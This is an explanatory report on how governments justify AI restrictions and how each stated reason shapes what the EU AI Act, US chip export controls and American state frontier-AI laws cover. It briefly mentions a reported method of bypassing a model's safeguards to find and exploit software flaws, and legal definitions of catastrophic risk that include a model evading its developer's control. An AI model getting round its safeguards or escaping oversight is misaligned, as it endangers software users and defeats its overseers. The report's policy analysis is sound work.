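# How the stated reason for restricting AI shapes what the restriction covers and whether it is accepted

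## AI restrictions and the reasons governments give for them

An AI restriction is any state measure that limits who may make, sell, export, import, access or use AI systems, the chips that run them, or AI services. Governments nearly always give a reason for such a measure. The stated rationale is the reason they put on record in a law, order, trade notification or press statement, and it may differ from the reason they act on. Four reasons recur: safety, national security, competition and human rights. Each reason leads officials to a different legal power, which largely determines what the measure covers.

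### Forms of restriction

A product rule sets conditions that a system must meet before anyone can sell it. The main example is the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), or AI Act, which requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to pass a conformity assessment, a check of the system and its paperwork against set requirements. A use ban forbids one application, whoever supplies the system. The AI Act also includes bans of this kind, such as its prohibition of certain AI systems that manipulate people's behaviour.

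An export control forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad, or to foreign persons, without a government licence for the particular transactions. The agency can refuse the licence or grant it with conditions. The best-known AI example is the US controls on advanced chips for China, which began in October 2022 and which The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls "sweeping, unilateral, extraterritorial". US law also has a "deemed export" rule, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country.

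Import and app bans keep a product out of a country or off its market. Executive Order 13873 gives the United States government a power of this kind and concerns foreign adversaries who exploit weaknesses in American information technology. In June 2026, the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) announced a vote to ban "nudifier" apps from any country. These apps make fake nude images of real people.

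Last, a government can limit access to a model that never leaves its developer's servers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Rules on AI models often depend on two technical terms. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Lawmakers favor it as a threshold because developers can count it before release, although it only roughly predicts a model's ability. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its numerical parameters, the "weights", so that anyone with enough computing power can run it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, which makes publication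 nearly irreversible.

### The four reasons

A safety rationale concerns harm that a system causes through failure or misuse, such as a wrong diagnosis or help with building a weapon. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, conclude that the EU, the United States and China use the same vocabulary to regulate different things. They measured which terms appear near each other in official texts more often than chance would predict. The term most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones, where a single word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. The choice of texts probably sharpens the contrast, because the EU sample includes a binding statute and the American one includes an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

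When governments restrict AI on national security grounds, they are concerned with hostile actors, above all foreign armies and intelligence services. Who obtains a system matters more to them than how well it works.

Competition has two conflicting senses. In competition law, the state protects rivals and customers from dominant firms, while in economic rivalry it tries to keep a national lead over other countries. The second sense overlaps with national security. Székely (2024), in *Export Restrictions in the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum Computing*, separates export controls that serve economic advantage from those that serve strategic ends, but finds the two "often intertwined" and counts "maintaining a technological edge over perceived adversaries" as strategic. Scholars call treating economic advantage as a security matter "securitization". Rivalry can also be a reason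 to loosen rules. The EU delayed parts of the AI Act in 2026 in the name of "competitiveness", a change that Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers mostly cosmetic. When the Trump administration withdrew its predecessor's worldwide controls on chips and model weights in May 2025, it complained that they "stifled American innovation".

A human rights rationale concerns people's privacy, free expression and equal treatment, but it can leave out other risks. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, does not specifically address the risk that AI could threaten human survival. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) argues that the EU uses the language of rights mainly to contain risks to the state. That motive is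 hard to prove from a legal text, and citizens can invoke a right in court whatever the legislature's motive was.

Many laws give several reasons. Article 1 of the AI Act lists the internal market, health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the environment and innovation. To find out which reason justifies a law, a reader has to look at the legal power under which it was made.

### From reason to scope

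To restrict AI for a given reason, officials need a statute, treaty article or emergency power that allows action for that reason. This legal basis also puts a particular agency in charge. The legal basis and the agency's practice determine the harm that officials have to show, the trigger (the fact that brings something under the rule), the exceptions, and the review open to those affected. The rule's scope is what it covers, minus its exceptions.

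The Commerce Department gave national security as its reason for the order to Anthropic and cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets the department's export control office require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither required proof that the models were defective. Export law regulates who receives an item, so the order applied by nationality and covered every foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once and without public consultation (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Two weeks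 later, a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5.

The order's scope did not match the concern behind it. According to public reports, officials feared a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards and using the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The order did not cover Americans, although an American criminal could have used that method as easily as a foreign one. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

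The EU instead based its AI Act on Articles 16 and 114 of the EU treaty, which cover data protection and the internal market, according to the preamble reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*. The internal market power suits common product rules, and the Act regulates AI systems much as older laws regulate lifts or toys. Its restrictions depend on a system's risk category, regardless of the nationality of its maker or user. The Act's main gap also follows from the limits of EU power. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and so does Article 2(3) of the Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces. A face-recognition system that needs an assessment when a police force buys it can therefore fall outside the Act when an intelligence service uses it purely for national security, even though the intrusion on the person being filmed is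 the same.

The powers a government has also shape the reasons it gives. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the Council on Foreign Relations describes the result as "ad hoc legal contortions" through export controls and similar tools. An official who worries about an unsafe model but has only an export statute will write a letter citing national security. The lack of a statute also limits what the government can require. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI created a voluntary review of new models before release, and Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that a mandatory permit would have needed a statute. The stated reason is therefore weaker evidence of a government's motive than it appears, and stronger evidence of which powers the government has.

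### Three senses of legitimacy

People who call a restriction legitimate may mean that it is legal, that it came from a fair process (one that is open, gives reasons and can be challenged), or that those it binds and other states accept it as justified.

The Anthropic order did better on legal authority than on fair process. Rozenshtein called its legal framework "facially plausible", while the Harvard Law Review essay judged its legal backing "novel and uncertain", chiefly because a person who sends prompts to a model never receives the underlying technology. Commerce did not publish the order, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reported that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company, an interested party, accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear,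 and grounded in technical facts".

Human rights lawyers use the word "legitimate" more narrowly. The *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, from the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on free expression and privacy, applies a three-part test under which a restriction on expression must have a clear legal basis, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. In this test, "legitimate" means only that the aim is on a fixed list, which covers the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals. Economic rivalry is not on the list, so a government with commercial motives has some incentive to cite national security instead.

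### Six questions for judging a restriction

1. *Where did the government state its reason, and under what power?* A reason in a statute or order binds officials more than a remark to reporters. Two days after the Anthropic order, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the flaw, as Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported. That is a complaint about conduct, and the legal grounds in the letter concern technology and foreign spies.

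2. *What harm must the government show?* The standard may be a risk of diversion, a danger to health, or abuse of a dominant position. The human rights test is among the strictest. The government has to identify the precise threat and a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and the threat.

3. *What triggers coverage?* A trigger can be a use, a capability, an amount of training compute, a firm's size, a nationality or a destination. Those whom the rule binds should be able to tell whether they meet it. Under the June 2026 executive order, the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered" through a classified benchmarking process, so a developer has to ask. By October the administration had still not published the wider framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the models it covers among the unknowns.

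4. *Do the exceptions fit the harm?* Early access for the operators of power grids and hospitals makes sense if the danger is an attack on their software. An exception for "trusted partners" that nobody defines may follow influence instead. Just Security's essay warns that such lists can entrench the leading AI firms.

5. *Who can check and contest the measure?* Parliaments, courts, other agencies and the public can all do some of this. The head of the US export control office told Congress that the Anthropic order had gone through no interagency review and had needed none, as S&P Global (2026) reported. That left the courts, where a customer with staff in Canada sued.

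6. *What will other states infer and do?* Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, draw the lesson for countries without a leading AI developer: the producing state can withdraw access within days, allies included. They recommend negotiated guarantees of access and open-weight models as a hedge. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that European and Asian customers were already looking for "less erratic" suppliers. How many will leave is uncertain, since the best American models remain ahead of the open ones. Governments can begin to plan for a cut-off long before their companies change supplier.

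### An invented example

Suppose a country wants to restrict a new model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Defenders could use it to repair their systems, and attackers could use it to break into them. Closed models are no longer the only ones with this ability. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 test by the British and American governments on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to cross. The strongest closed models, with safeguards switched off, completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts, and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten.

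The government could give any of the four reasons. The table uses competition in the competition-law sense.

| Reason and agency | Harm to show | Trigger | Rule | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: product regulator | Unskilled users can produce working attacks | Score on a flaw-finding test | No release without tested safeguards | Vetted security teams |
| National security: export control office | Hostile states could obtain the ability | User's nationality or location | Licence for foreign users | Allied governments and approved partners |
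| Competition: competition authority | A dominant developer shuts out rival security firms | Developer's market power | Access for rivals on fair terms | Developers without market power |
| Human rights: data protection authority | Users break into people's private devices | Use on a device without the owner's consent | Ban on that use, for police as well | Court warrant |

The safety rule hinders a criminal inside the country, but the export rule does not. A foreign student who checks hospital software at a local university needs a licence under the export rule, but the human rights rule does not restrict her as long as the hospital agrees. The safety regulator can stop a small company before it publishes its model's weights. The competition authority has no interest in so small a firm, and the export office's own law may prevent it from acting. US export regulations, for example, exempt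 software that is already in wide circulation.

The competition rule widens access while the safety and security rules narrow it, so a government that adopts all four has to decide which takes priority. For example, a regulator that gives access to ten vetted security teams also decides which ten companies may sell the best protection.

The table leaves out economic rivalry because a restriction made for that reason would look almost exactly like one made for national security, with the same office, licences and trigger. The two would differ in their exceptions. A government that feared hostile hackers would have good reason to let allied countries' security firms use the model, since they defend networks connected to its own. If it refused those firms but gave its own companies unrestricted use, it would probably be protecting a commercial lead.

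## Judging a restriction justified by safety

A safety rule normally applies because of what a system does or what people use it for, regardless of who made it. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers any company that places an AI system on the Union market, wherever it is based, and companies outside the EU when someone in the Union uses their system's output. The current wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Under these rules, a hiring tool from Texas faces the same requirements as one from Toulouse. By contrast, the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models sorted users by nationality.

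EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, describes four levels of risk in the Act, based on how a system is used. The top level is banned uses, and the second is high-risk systems. Systems at the third level, such as chatbots, only have to disclose that they are machines, and the rest have almost no duties. General-purpose models have separate rules because one model can have many uses, such as writing a poem or screening a job applicant.

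### Legal basis and the harm to show

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), rests mainly on the internal market power in Article 114 of the EU treaty, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that products can move freely between member states. Its other basis, Article 16 on personal data, supports only a few provisions, mainly on police use of biometric tools. The EU has no general treaty power over public safety, so it makes AI safer by regulating the market for it.

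As a result, EU lawmakers had to show that differing national rules would divide the market, but did not have to prove that AI causes a particular amount of harm. For the same reason, the duties are tied to market events, chiefly "placing on the market" (the first supply of a system or model in the Union) and "putting into service" (supply for first use, including the supplier's own use).

The EU can use Article 114 for laws with almost any aim, so it is a poor guide to a law's purpose. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, and cited Article 114 alone. Yet the same regulation bans "nudifier" apps, which lawmakers defended on grounds of dignity and protection from abuse. In EU law, the treaty article helps explain a rule's form more than its purpose, which is given in the recitals, the numbered explanations before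 the articles.

The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Lawmakers estimated this risk in advance for whole categories of systems. The provider of a CV filter has to show that the filter meets the requirements, so an authority does not have to show that it has treated anyone unfairly. This suits a preventive rule, but harmless systems in a listed category bear the same costs as dangerous ones.

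### High-risk systems

A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers a system that is a product, or a safety component of one, when EU product law already requires an outside check, as with many medical devices. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples.

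The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk-management process, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation and keep automatic logs. The system must allow human oversight and be suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. A conformity assessment then checks whether the Act's requirements are met.

The Act allows exemptions from its broad categories. A provider may treat its Annex III system as outside the high-risk class if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk. It must document this assessment and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. The company that gains most from the exemption is therefore the first to judge whether it applies. The 2026 amendments reduced the information that providers must register.

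Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only helps users or improves efficiency does not count merely because it runs inside a regulated machine. A program that schedules factory maintenance to save money would normally not count, unless a fault in it could injure someone.

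### General-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP

For general-purpose models, the main trigger is training compute. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning possible harm on the scale of the whole Union market, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the compliance website Agent Liability EU, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish or supply certain information and keep a copyright policy. Providers above the threshold must also test their models against adversarial attack, secure them, report serious incidents and cooperate with the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement unit.

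The threshold is only a presumption, because compute is a rough predictor of ability. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold. The threshold therefore determines who has to make the argument. A fixed cut-off would be simpler to apply, but it would exempt dangerous models below it.

### The exclusions

An exclusion fits a safety reason if the danger it leaves out is smaller than the danger the rule covers. Some of the AI Act's main exclusions meet this test better than others.

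The EU AI Act excludes AI used for defence and national security, even when a private contractor operates the system. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* bases this exclusion on the limits of EU power and on public international law, which governs military activity. Neither reason concerns the size of the danger, which seems no smaller than in civilian uses, since a mistake in a targeting system can kill.

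Two provisions exempt research. One covers systems that exist solely for scientific research, and the other covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. Lawmakers cited respect for freedom of science, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of Recital 25. The second exemption ends when the system goes on sale, and it does not cover tests in real-world conditions. This works well for a CV filter, because a laboratory prototype does not reject real applicants. It works less well for the most capable models, which could be stolen or could escape their developer's control before release. The American state laws discussed below address this period by requiring large developers to send officials regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

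The EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, except high-risk systems, banned practices and systems with transparency duties. The exemption therefore mostly covers low-risk software that would have had few duties anyway. Open release also removes some documentation duties for general-purpose models, but only if they don't pose systemic risk. That limit is sensible because a developer cannot recall published weights. However, an open model that has dangerous abilities but was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP keeps the relief until the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk.

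### Dates now in force

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Since the Digital Omnibus, the main dates are:

- 2 February 2025: the original bans
- 2 August 2025: duties for providers of general-purpose models
- 2 August 2026: most other provisions, and the AI Office's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models
- 2 December 2026: the new bans on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, and the end of a four-month grace period for marking AI-generated content
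- 2 December 2027: requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III, originally due on 2 August 2026
- 2 August 2028: requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027

The recitals attribute the delay to late standards. A harmonised standard is a technical document that turns a general requirement, such as "robustness", into something an engineer can test. A company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. European standards bodies had not finished these standards, and many member states had not set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act needs. Without the delay, companies would have had to guess what compliance meant, and some would have had nobody to certify it.

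The EU stated that the changes would not reduce the level of protection. That is fair for the final requirements for most systems, but people lose protection until those requirements apply. If a hiring system rejects an applicant in early 2027, the applicant cannot rely on requirements that were due to apply the previous August.

A transitional rule extends the gap. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it may keep selling units of the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to launch shortly before the deadline and then avoid redesigning the product, even where a redesign would make it safer.

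The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's direct requirements and into the EU's machinery law. The Commission must write equivalent requirements there, to apply by 2 August 2028. Whether protection stays the same depends on that text.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have adopted safety laws for the largest models. The laws are *California Senate Bill 53* (2025, in AGORA's archive of AI legislation), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

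The laws define catastrophic risk almost identically, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

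| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
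| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |

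Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. None of the laws sets a safety level that models must reach, or lets officials block a release because they consider the model dangerous. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill written for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls this a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. New York and Illinois come closest to requiring a licence, since a large developer may not operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the costs.

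Illinois adds an outside audit. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the audit has the same limit as the rest of the law, because a company that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass.

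The three states' fines are small compared with the European ones. According to Agent Liability EU, the AI Act's maximum fine for most violations is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and €35 million or 7 per cent for banned practices. In any of the three states, a first fine would cost a company with revenue just above $500 million at most about 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

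### Revenue as a safety threshold

A model's ability to help someone make a weapon does not depend on its developer's sales. A well-funded laboratory with no product, or a company that gives its weights away, could train a model on 10²⁶ operations and earn nothing. Such a developer would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report covering matters such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It would not have to assess catastrophic risk or write a safety framework. It also could not be fined under these laws for failing to report an incident, because the penalty clauses apply only to large developers.

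California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be needed.

The revenue threshold is usually defended as a way to spare small firms, but the compute threshold already excludes nearly all of them. In an earlier analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that a revenue test would "avoid over-burdening smaller startups". A young company may indeed lack the staff for a framework, regular assessments and an annual audit. But the revenue test matters only for a company that can afford one of the largest training runs in the world and still earns less than $500 million.

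A better argument for the test is certainty, since a company knows last year's revenue before it starts training and an outsider can often check the figure. When the state's technology department reviews the law's definitions, SB 53 requires it to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law applies to it, how simple the test is, and whether others can verify the answer. Revenue does well on all three criteria but is a poor measure of danger. The laws partly correct for this by counting the revenue of affiliates, so a large group cannot avoid the duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

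The $500 million revenue threshold seems to be the result of bargaining. California's legislators raised it from $100 million, dropped independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, all to meet opponents' concerns. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 identified developers by the cost of their compute, and that New York's lawmakers also agreed to switch to the $500 million test. Hochul objected in her memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a clash between technology industry pressure and sponsors who wanted stronger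 rules. Both accounts can be true, but a need for clearer wording does not explain lower fines.

A drafter who wants to protect small firms without weakening the safety justification could make their duties less expensive instead of exempting them. Every developer above the compute threshold would have to assess catastrophic risk and would face a penalty for hiding an incident, but only large developers would have to pay for a yearly audit.

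### Thresholds that age

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year as chips improve and spending grows. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and will become outdated sooner. If the projections are right, more small firms will cross the threshold, which will strengthen the argument for exempting them.

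The same threshold can also become too high. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same compute, so a model below the threshold may match an older one above it. The three states partly address this by counting compute from fine-tuning and other later training as well as the original run, but that does not help with a model that needed less compute in the first place.

A rule on a changing technology needs someone with the power to update it. The Commission can amend the EU threshold without a new act of Parliament. In California, legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the technology department will recommend changes each year, starting by January 2027, which will take effect only if the legislature passes them.

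### Who can check and contest

Providers in the EU have a right to be heard before a market surveillance authority acts against them, and they can go to court. Anyone with grounds to believe a company has broken the AI Act can complain to an authority, and people affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask for an explanation.

The American laws give outsiders less. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law gives private parties no right to do so. Incident reports are exempt from public records laws in all three states. The public will see anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Secrecy is reasonable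 for a report that describes how to misuse a model, but it means that employees are the most likely to reveal problems. SB 53 and SB 315 protect safety staff who report serious dangers to officials.

### Reactions abroad

The AI Act applies the same rules to foreign and European companies, but it affects them unevenly because American and Chinese developers train most of the largest models. The EU notified the draft to the World Trade Organization in November 2021 under the Technical Barriers to Trade Agreement, which lets other members question a product rule before its adoption.

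The most prominent objections have come from the US government. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and he objected to foreign governments tightening rules on American technology companies. Because his complaint concerned cost and national advantage, a safety regulator cannot answer it with better evidence of danger, though such evidence would help show that the rule is not protectionism.

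Other countries have borrowed selectively from the Act. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and lending, and requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. It has no list of banned uses, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. Vietnam's AI law of December 2025 also sorts systems by risk.

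One bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have treated a developer as meeting part of the state's requirements if it agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. SB 315 as enacted recognises only federal rules as equivalent, and only if they also require independent audits. A developer that sells in both Europe and Illinois can reuse much of the same paperwork, but it still has to satisfy each regulator separately.

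## Judging a restriction justified by national security: AI chips

The United States restricts exports of the processors used to train and run large AI models. Unlike the safety laws, these rules depend on who will have the computing power. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, needs a licence to sell a processor in Shenzhen that it can sell freely in Texas.

Chips are easier to control than software. A handful of companies design the best ones, TSMC of Taiwan makes most of them, and each one has to be physically shipped. Without large numbers of chips, a developer struggles to train a leading model even when the methods are public.

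### The reason and the statute behind it

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the chip rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows controls for national security and foreign policy. Congress found in the Act that national security requires American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. Staying ahead of China therefore fits the Act's idea of security, and officials can openly give it as a reason for the rules.

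Officials have given both reasons. In October 2022 the Bureau warned that advanced chips would help China build weapons, plan military operations faster and abuse human rights. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft" and "weaponized disinformation" among the threats. It uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" to mean AI because an executive order changed the Bureau's terminology. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, praised the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying he expected it to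 strengthen national security laws and "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

The government restricts exports of a whole class of chips, and an exporter has to persuade licensing officials that a sale is acceptable. The government does not have to show that a particular buyer will help an army.

### How a chip comes under the rules

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going, who owns the buyer and what the buyer will use it for.

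The main measure of a chip's computing power is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations the chip performs each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's A100 performs about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 5,000. The October 2022 rule covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded by offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second.

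A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the data-exchange test. It added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that customers could not buy many small chips instead of a few large ones. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Exporters also had to notify the government before selling China chips in a lower band, which started at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of modest density. Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below that threshold.

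Nvidia could design chips to stay under each published threshold. The H20 was slow at the calculations that TPP measures, but it could read its memory faster than the much more powerful H100, and fast memory helps when a company runs a finished model for many users. A limit on processing power alone does not cover memory speed. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reported in 2023 that observers expected updates to the restrictions at least once a year.

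The 2023 revision also widened the tests of destination and ownership. It required licences for exports to about 40 more countries through which chips might reach China, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It also covered companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in Macau or one of the more than 20 countries, including China, under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5" in American regulations). The rules also covered end use, requiring a licence for much weaker goods if the exporter knew they would go into a Chinese supercomputer.

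This combination keeps the rules narrower than a flat ban but makes them harder to follow. An exporter can read a chip's TPP from a data sheet, but it is much harder to find out who ultimately owns a customer or what that customer will do with the chip in two years.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, divided countries into three tiers:

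- The United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive chips without a numerical limit.
- Most other countries, about 120 of them, each had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100 chips. Approved data centres could receive more, and small orders did not count.
- Countries under an arms embargo, and Macau, remained subject to a presumption that the Bureau would refuse a licence.

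*Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accept security conditions. The rule's country tiers fitted that purpose badly, since they capped chip exports to Poland, a NATO member, but not to neutral Ireland. The rule also contained limits that had little to do with smuggling. An American cloud company that wanted a general authorisation to build data centres abroad had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. That requirement makes sense if the aim is to keep the largest training sites at home, which is closer to economic rivalry than to security.

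In *New AI-chip curbs exhibit US' omnipresent specter of 'national security'* (China Daily, 2025), Hong Kong solicitor Virginia Lee called security a "guise" for holding back China's AI industry and pointed to the exemption for 18 "trusted nations". The domestic quota supports her claim better than the exemption, which is weak evidence because a government that feared diversion would also trust some countries more than others.

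The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported that the Bureau warned the same day that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law. Commerce promised a replacement rule, which took eighteen months.

According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, Commerce left a gap in its chip controls on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries when it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. About a year later, it issued guidance that it would enforce the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries abroad. Nobody has established how many chips these companies bought in the meantime, and the guidance let data centres keep using those chips.

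### Licences in return for revenue

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which in practice stopped sales. In July the government reversed course, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay it 15 per cent of their revenue from the chip sales it allowed in China. President Trump told reporters that he had first asked for 20 per cent. Few H20s reached China afterwards, partly because Chinese officials, citing their own security concerns, discouraged companies from buying them.

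In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the licence threshold and nearly seven times the H20's score. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips. The conditions on these sales, most of them set out in the Federal Register, serve different aims.

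| Condition | Effect |
|---|---|
| The buyer has shown sufficient security procedures | Makes it harder for others to obtain the chips |
| An independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips | Confirms that they are no more powerful than the licence allows |
| There is enough supply in the United States | Protects American customers from shortages |
| Production for China does not take factory capacity from American orders for similar or better chips | Protects American customers from shortages |
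| Sales to China stay within half of the volume sold in the United States | Limits China's computing power, but the limit rises whenever American sales rise |
| The government receives 25 per cent | Raises revenue |

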